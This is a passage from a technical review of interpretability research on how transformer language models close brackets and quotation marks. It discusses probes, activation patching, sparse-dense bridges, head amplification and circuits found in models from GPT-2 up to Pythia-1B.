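Activation patching also points to the second layer. Sharma and colleagues changed an opener's type so that the model answered incorrectly, then restored the original activations at the position that predicts the closer. Restoring them before the second attention layer never corrected the answer, so the opener's type had not yet reached that position. Restoring them after this layer always did, but they point out that the architecture guarantees this, because every later step depends only on the restored activations.

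### Is depth really unused?

Sharma and colleagues conclude that depth and distance are readable but "not causally necessary". The evidence for the attention connection is much stronger than the evidence for this negative claim.

The distance probe was already inaccurate on ordinary test strings. Its R² was −0.17, which means its squared errors were larger than those from always guessing the average. The probe captured only a weak tendency, so deleting its directions may have left most of the information about distance in place.

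The deletion method also seems to miss information the model must be using. A linear probe identified the type of the top bracket on the stack with 100 percent accuracy, but deleting its direction from the residual stream did much less damage than blocking attention. Sharma and colleagues take this to mean that the model uses the stack top in its attention pattern rather than in the residual stream. But the attention head can affect the answer only by writing to the residual stream, so the type must be there in some form. The deletion probably left enough of it for the model to answer.

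Timing could explain the depth result. The probes read the residual stream after the second layer, when the head has already found the stack top. If depth is also deleted there, the deletion comes too late to affect the search. Yao and colleagues' network depends on depth by design, but once the lookup is done, it too could produce the right type of closing bracket without depth.

An experiment in the appendix fits this explanation. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions from the second layer's queries and keys, the share of attention on the stack top fell by 0.78 with 8 dimensions and 0.89 with 32. They write that attention probably does use this information. However, they report no comparison with random directions, which matters because removing just two random directions from the residual stream had lowered accuracy by about 20 points on average.

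A more specific test would change only the depth signal in the query, from 3 to 2. If the model searches by depth, its attention should move outward to the opener at depth 2.

### Why these models learned a lookup

Sharma and colleagues found sharp, stack-like attention in nearly every model, while Wen and colleagues found that it was uncommon. The difference may come from the languages they used. The uniform-attention solution in the table above uses one coordinate for every combination of type and depth. Wen and colleagues used 2 types and 4 levels, so 8 combinations, and their models had 50 dimensions. Sharma and colleagues used Dyck-(20, 10), which has 200 combinations, but their models had at most 64 dimensions. A stack-like lookup is easier to fit because it only has to retrieve one bracket's type. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because models can represent more features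 than they have dimensions. Training models of the same width on languages with progressively more bracket types would test it.

Even on Dyck-(20, 10), training does not always produce the same circuit. A model trained from one random starting point reached similar accuracy but used the first attention layer for the specialized work. The strings `([[]]` and `(([[]` show that this layer cannot always identify the top of the stack, so the model must do something more complicated. Sharma and colleagues leave open what that is.

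They saw similar variation when they trained the same architecture to match a verb to its subject in artificial English sentences. Blocking attention to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four models. In the fourth, they had to block it in both layers.

### What carries over from one opener

Nested matching also needs one component of the string-closing circuit, a head that copies an opener's type to the end of the prompt. The second-layer head in most of Sharma and colleagues' models does this too. But the string-closing head responds to every opener, including those already closed, so a bracket version of it would have the same trouble after `([]` that the simplified string circuit has with two strings in one prompt.

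A program head would have a similar problem if its rule were "attend to the most recent opener". Its rule would need to account for depth, which it would have to compute or get from an earlier part of the model. A proof about a one-opener circuit doesn't cover any of this, because every opener in its domain is still open.

Even a very small domain exposes the difference. With two types of bracket and a maximum depth of 2, there are eight valid prompts of length three. "Copy the first opener" and "copy the last opener" are each right on six of them, while the stack rule is right on all eight. Another rule is also right on all eight: copy the first opener if the last token is a closing bracket, and otherwise copy the last opener. This rule fails once the domain includes `([()`, where the right answer is `]` and the rule gives `)`.

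## What carries over to densely trained language models

Most of the circuits so far come from models that researchers trained for the purpose, with sparse weights, a tiny vocabulary or nothing but brackets to read. The language models that people use are dense and much larger. A small circuit could be informative about them in three ways:

- The larger model solves the same task.
- It solves the task with a similar mechanism.
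- The small circuit predicts what the larger model will do, including where it fails.

Running prompts shows whether a model solves the task but not how, because averaging brackets and counting them give the same answers on short lists. To test for a particular mechanism, a researcher has to change a specific quantity inside the larger model and check that the output changes as the mechanism requires. To test whether the small circuit predicts the larger model's behavior, a researcher derives a particular error from the circuit and looks for it in the larger model. The best example is the bracket-depth circuit's error on long lists, which also appeared in dense models of similar ability.

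Whether the prediction holds in a large model doesn't settle whether the mechanism carries over. The model might contain the averaging head along with other parts that correct it on long lists, so the prediction would fail even though the mechanism carried over. Or the model might lose track of long lists for an unrelated reason, and the prediction would succeed without any shared mechanism.

### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

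Gao and colleagues made a first attempt to test the mechanism directly. They trained a weight-sparse model and a set of bridges alongside a dense model that was already trained. A bridge before every attention layer and every MLP layer maps between the two models' residual streams. Its encoder turns a dense-model activation vector into a sparse-model one, and its decoder does the reverse.

Besides the ordinary loss for predicting text, training minimizes three others:

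1. The error when a bridge translates one model's activations into the other's, in both directions.
2. The difference in output when the dense model runs up to some point, a bridge translates its activations, and the sparse model finishes the computation.
3. The same difference when the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes.

In both hybrid runs, the target is the dense model's original output. A four-layer model has four attention layers and four MLP layers, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to mix layers from the two models. Gao and colleagues would ideally train on every mixture, but they use only those that switch models once.

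The bridges make it possible to edit the dense model through the sparse one. Suppose a channel in the sparse model is 2 after a double quote and −2 after a single quote. Changing double to single means adding −4 to it. If the bridge translates one unit of this channel into (0.5, −0.25, 0) in the dense model, the edit there is

−4 × (0.5, −0.25, 0) = (−2, 1, 0).

The researcher multiplies this vector by a steering strength between 0 (no change) and 1 (the full change), then adds it to the dense model's residual stream.

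### Steering the type of a quotation mark

For the quote-closing task, Gao and colleagues used two four-layer models, one dense and one sparse. They pruned the sparse model and found a circuit that "qualitatively resembles" the 12-node one. From this circuit they picked a channel, at the input to the last attention layer, that classifies the quote type. When they gave the dense model a prompt with a double-quoted string and steered this channel toward its single-quote value, the dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply.

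Gao and colleagues repeated the procedure on `while_return_true`, a task where a colon should follow `while True` and a new line should follow `return True`, using a second sparse model bridged to the same dense model. The channel they chose is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which should end in a colon. Steering a `return True` prompt toward the `while True` value raised the dense model's probability of a colon, but less steeply. They describe this as partially editing the dense model's representation.

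The positions of the edits may explain some of the difference. The quote edit comes before the last attention layer, so that layer can still carry the changed quote type to the end of the string. The other edit comes just before the last MLP layer, when earlier layers may already have written a preference for a new line into the residual stream, and the edit doesn't remove that preference. The bridge may also have captured only part of what the dense model represents about the line.

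The quote result is good evidence that the dense model stores the quote type in roughly the direction the bridge found, and that its later layers use it. Any model that solves the task must contain this information in some form, but the experiment also shows that a single linear edit at this point is enough to shift the answer.

The resemblance between the bridged models is much weaker evidence that dense models and independently trained sparse models arrive at the same circuit. Training on the hybrid runs rewards the sparse model for holding information at the same stage as the dense model and in a form the dense model can use, so it produced part of the resemblance. Nobody bridged the sparse model with the 12-node circuit to a dense one. The argument from that circuit to the dense model therefore depends on a third model, the bridged sparse one, whose circuit is only qualitatively similar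 to the 12-node circuit.

The two models also have the same number of layers, only four, so each sparse layer can correspond to one dense layer. A dense model with 30 layers could spread the computation of one sparse layer over several of its own, and the experiment doesn't show how well bridges would work in that case.

Steering the quote type tests only half of the mechanism, because the 12-node circuit also has a detector that determines where the head attends. A follow-up could lower the detector's activation at the opening quote and map that change to the dense model. If the dense model works the same way, it should assign lower probability to both quotation marks instead of switching from one to the other. A stricter test of shared mechanism would be to train the two models separately, freeze them, and only then fit the maps between them.

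### Do the same tokens give both models trouble?

Gao and colleagues also compared sparse and dense models token by token. The two kinds of model predict largely the same tokens badly, and the correlation is about as high as between two dense models trained from different random starting points. They offer this as preliminary evidence that the two kinds of model behave somewhat similarly.

Much of that correlation probably comes from how predictable the text is. Any competent model of Python predicts `np` after `import numpy as`, and the name a programmer picks for a new variable is hard for every model to predict. Two models can make similar predictions in both cases and still close strings in different ways, and tokens that close a string are too rare to affect the correlation much.

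The comparison with two dense models is a sensible baseline for behavior, but it does not show that the models share a mechanism. In experiments by Sharma and colleagues on nested brackets, a model with a different random initialization reached similar accuracy but did the specialized work in a different layer. It would be more informative to compare only closing quotes and check whether the two models fail on the same strings, such as those that follow a finished string of the other quote type.

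### Closing parentheses in seven pretrained models

*Failure by Interference* is the most detailed study of closing brackets in larger models that were not trained for interpretability. It covers seven models with 124 million to about 7 billion parameters: four sizes of GPT-2, CodeLlama-7b, Llama2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. The task is a form of bracket depth in which the prompt is a comment such as `#print the string 123`, followed by a line such as `print(str(str(123`, and the model has to supply between one and four closing parentheses. Each of the four answers is a single token in all seven models.

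The study covers only attention heads and neurons that contribute directly to the prediction at the last position. A head or neuron counts as accurate on an answer if, by itself, it would raise that answer's score more than the other three on at least 70 percent of the prompts that require it. The table shows how many attention heads are accurate on exactly one, two, three or four of the answers.

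| Model | Heads in total | One answer | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 384 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 720 | 18 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 38 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 1,024 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama2-7b | 1,024 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 1,024 | 23 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

A head in the one-answer column may not be tracking depth. A head that always favors a single `)` also lands there, because it is right on every prompt that needs one parenthesis and wrong on all the others. Only heads that are accurate on two or more answers must be responding to the prompt, and no model has more than seven of them.

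Head 0 in layer 30 of CodeLlama-7b is almost always right on all four answers. The full model averages 96 percent accuracy on the same prompts, so the rest of the network makes this head's answer slightly worse.

This head attends mainly to the first function name. If that name is `print`, everything before it is the same whether the line needs one parenthesis or four, so the value the head copies from that token must also be the same. The depth would then have to affect how strongly the head attends to that token, or the little attention it gives to others. That is unlike the string-closing head, whose attention stays the same while the value it copies changes. It is closer to the thresholding head in the bracket-depth circuit, whose attention weight encodes the answer. I don't know of any test of this interpretation.

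Individual neurons also work differently in bracket closing than in quote closing. Neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama-7b promotes `)` when its activation is negative and both `)))` and `))))` when it is positive. Its activation averages −1.04 on prompts that need one parenthesis and 1.29 on prompts that need four. Quote closing has only two answers, so the sign of a single channel can distinguish them. The parenthesis task has four, and this neuron's sign doesn't separate `)))` from `))))`, so the model needs other components to do that. The small circuits may be simple partly because their tasks offer only two choices.

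### Turning up the reliable heads

To test whether unreliable parts of the model outweigh reliable ones, the researchers ranked the heads by reliability and multiplied the output of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. In a hypothetical case, the reliable heads give the right answer 2 logits and the others give a wrong answer 3. Multiplying the reliable heads' output by 1.6 raises their total to 3.2, so the right answer scores higher.

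GPT-2 XL's accuracy rose from 0 to about 100 percent on prompts that need three or four parentheses after the researchers amplified ten of its 1,200 heads. When they amplified 60 heads, every model reached about 100 percent on every answer, except GPT-2 Small when it needed four parentheses. Amplifying the top 20 heads barely changed how well CodeLlama-7b and Pythia-6.9b wrote whole functions on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, but Llama2-7b improved from 11.58 to 17.07 percent.

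So these models contain a usable answer even when they give a wrong one. But a head that can fix the answer when amplified isn't necessarily one the model normally depends on. In Pythia-6.9b, amplifying either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy to about 100 percent. This result and the GPT-2-scale bracket circuit that kept all 144 heads both suggest that dense models spread bracket closing over many parts.

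The study reveals little about where those heads get their information, because it leaves out effects that act through later layers. When the researchers also amplified five upstream heads, which act at earlier positions, GPT-2 Medium's accuracy fell from about 100 to 4 percent. They also warn that their synthetic prompts may exaggerate how well steering works.

*Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, an earlier study of CodeLlama-7b, shows that errors would be hard to predict from depth alone. The model was right on 76.2 percent of the 84 prompts that needed three closing parentheses and on all 28 that needed four. The two sets used different functions and data types, so the surrounding code may matter more than the number of parentheses.

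### Nested brackets in a billion-parameter model

Circuit studies of these tasks in larger models are rare. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a quote-closing circuit in a pretrained model larger than GPT-2 Small. For brackets, the largest case is Pythia-1B, an ordinary dense model in which *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) studies nested matching.

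Pythia-1B has 128 attention heads and 16 MLP layers, or 144 components. (The match with the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small is a coincidence.) Ji and colleagues assigned 26 of them to five stages:

| Stage | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode the current token | First MLP layer and all eight heads of the first layer |
| Update the stack | Five MLP layers and three heads |
| Read the type of bracket required | Five heads in later layers |
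| Turn the type into a closing bracket | One MLP layer |
| Shape the final prediction | The last three MLP layers |

On strings with four types of bracket, the model's most likely next token is the correct closer at only 59.5 percent of the positions where the string closes a bracket. When the comparison includes only the four closers, the model ranks the correct one first at 86 percent of these positions. This projected decision hides cases where the model ranks the correct closer above the other three but ranks an opening bracket higher still. Such cases are common. Opening brackets, which are also legal at most of these positions, make up 77 percent of the model's errors.

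Ji and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the stack. They fitted a 24-dimensional set of directions that encode which levels of the stack are occupied and by which type, and removed these directions from the output of the components that update the stack. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4 to 14.8 percent, while removing random sets of directions of the same size left accuracy between 58.4 and 62.6 percent. This is direct evidence that a pretrained model uses the stack, and several of the smaller studies lack this kind of control.

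They also found that a linear probe could read nesting depth fairly accurately (R² of 0.864) from the untrained model on strings with two types of bracket. Being able to read depth from a large model is therefore not evidence that the model has learned to count.

In outline, this circuit resembles the quote circuits, in which an early MLP layer processes the opener and later heads fetch its type. But it is far less compact, and it is not exact. To find candidates, Ji and colleagues restored components until they had recovered 80 percent of the correct closer's lead over a wrong one. They did not look for the circuit in natural text. They mainly study a measure of how tightly training has constrained each component's weights, which they compare with the damage from removing the component. The rank correlation is 0.64 on the synthetic strings but only 0.16 on brackets in natural contexts. Even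 within one model, results on strings of bare brackets may be a poor guide to how it handles brackets in code.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) analyze a dense model with four layers and 67 million parameters at a finer grain. They split each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents, and require that the model still work when an adversary removes any subcomponents that a given input does not need. They then trace how the subcomponents interact to produce the output on particular inputs, with bracket closing as one of two case studies. Such an explanation starts from particular inputs, whereas the 12-node circuit handles every prompt in its task. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that robustness to the adversary's removals allows these explanations to be combined into more general ones.

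### Why not train large sparse models?

Researchers could avoid the diffuse circuits of dense models by training a capable sparse model and studying that instead, but this takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, partly because of hardware. Gao and colleagues report that the units of an H100 chip that multiply solid blocks of numbers perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the units that can skip scattered zeros perform about 60 trillion. Skipping zeros can therefore be faster only when fewer than about 1 in 16 weights is non-zero. In practice, they found that it was faster below 1 percent.

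Training a sparse model requires computing an update for every weight, including the 999 in 1,000 that will be set to zero, because a zeroed weight can become non-zero again. Training also works better when the model starts dense and becomes sparse slowly, so the model is far from sparse for much of the run. Gao and colleagues think better algorithms could reduce the compute needed, but they do not expect sparse models to become as efficient as dense ones.

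Circuit size is a separate problem that more efficient training would not solve. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented on the summary by Gao and colleagues that whatever represents a model's high-level goals presumably takes far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The researchers expect "extremely large and complicated circuits" for complex behavior in capable models, even under optimistic assumptions, and think people may need automated tools to understand them. They also acknowledge that some behavior may have no simple description.

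OpenAI names two ways to reduce the compute needed for training: making sparse training more efficient and extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) takes the second approach. It rewrites a pretrained model's weight matrices as units with few connections, then searches for circuits among those units.

Making a model sparse can also change the circuits being studied. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains dense models further until their attention becomes sparse. In GPT-2, the resulting circuits overlapped with the dense ones by only about 40 to 50 percent. The researchers consider this expected because they aim to reorganize the computation rather than preserve it. The low overlap is still a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know how the original model closes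 a bracket.

### The hope that simple motifs recur

Gao and colleagues find it plausible that Transformers learn "universal circuit motifs", or recurring patterns of computation, in sparse and dense models of all sizes. A motif could recur in a dense model even if the small circuit does not reappear neuron by neuron. Researchers could then use a catalog of motifs from sparse models, perhaps up to the level of GPT-3, to decide what to look for in frontier models, which would be too expensive to analyze completely.

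Sheng and Fu cite earlier work which found that algorithms and types of component can persist across training and model size even when the individual heads that implement them change. The coarse similarity between the two quote circuits is consistent with this finding, as is the pattern in Pythia-1B, where later heads retrieve the type of an earlier bracket.

A motif has to be specific enough that a model could lack it. "An attention head brings information about the opener to the end" describes every possible solution to quote closing, so finding it again in a larger model would be uninformative. The string-closing circuit suggests a narrower motif in which one signal determines where the head attends, a separate signal carries the quote type, and the attention does not depend on that type.

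Researchers could test for that motif in CodeLlama-7b or a similar model by running a double-quoted and a single-quoted version of the same string and exchanging only the attention weights of the relevant heads between the two runs. If the motif is present, the model should still close each string correctly, while exchanging only the values should make it produce the wrong mark. A dense model that fails this test could still close every string correctly in ordinary runs, for example by using one set of heads for single quotes and another for double quotes.
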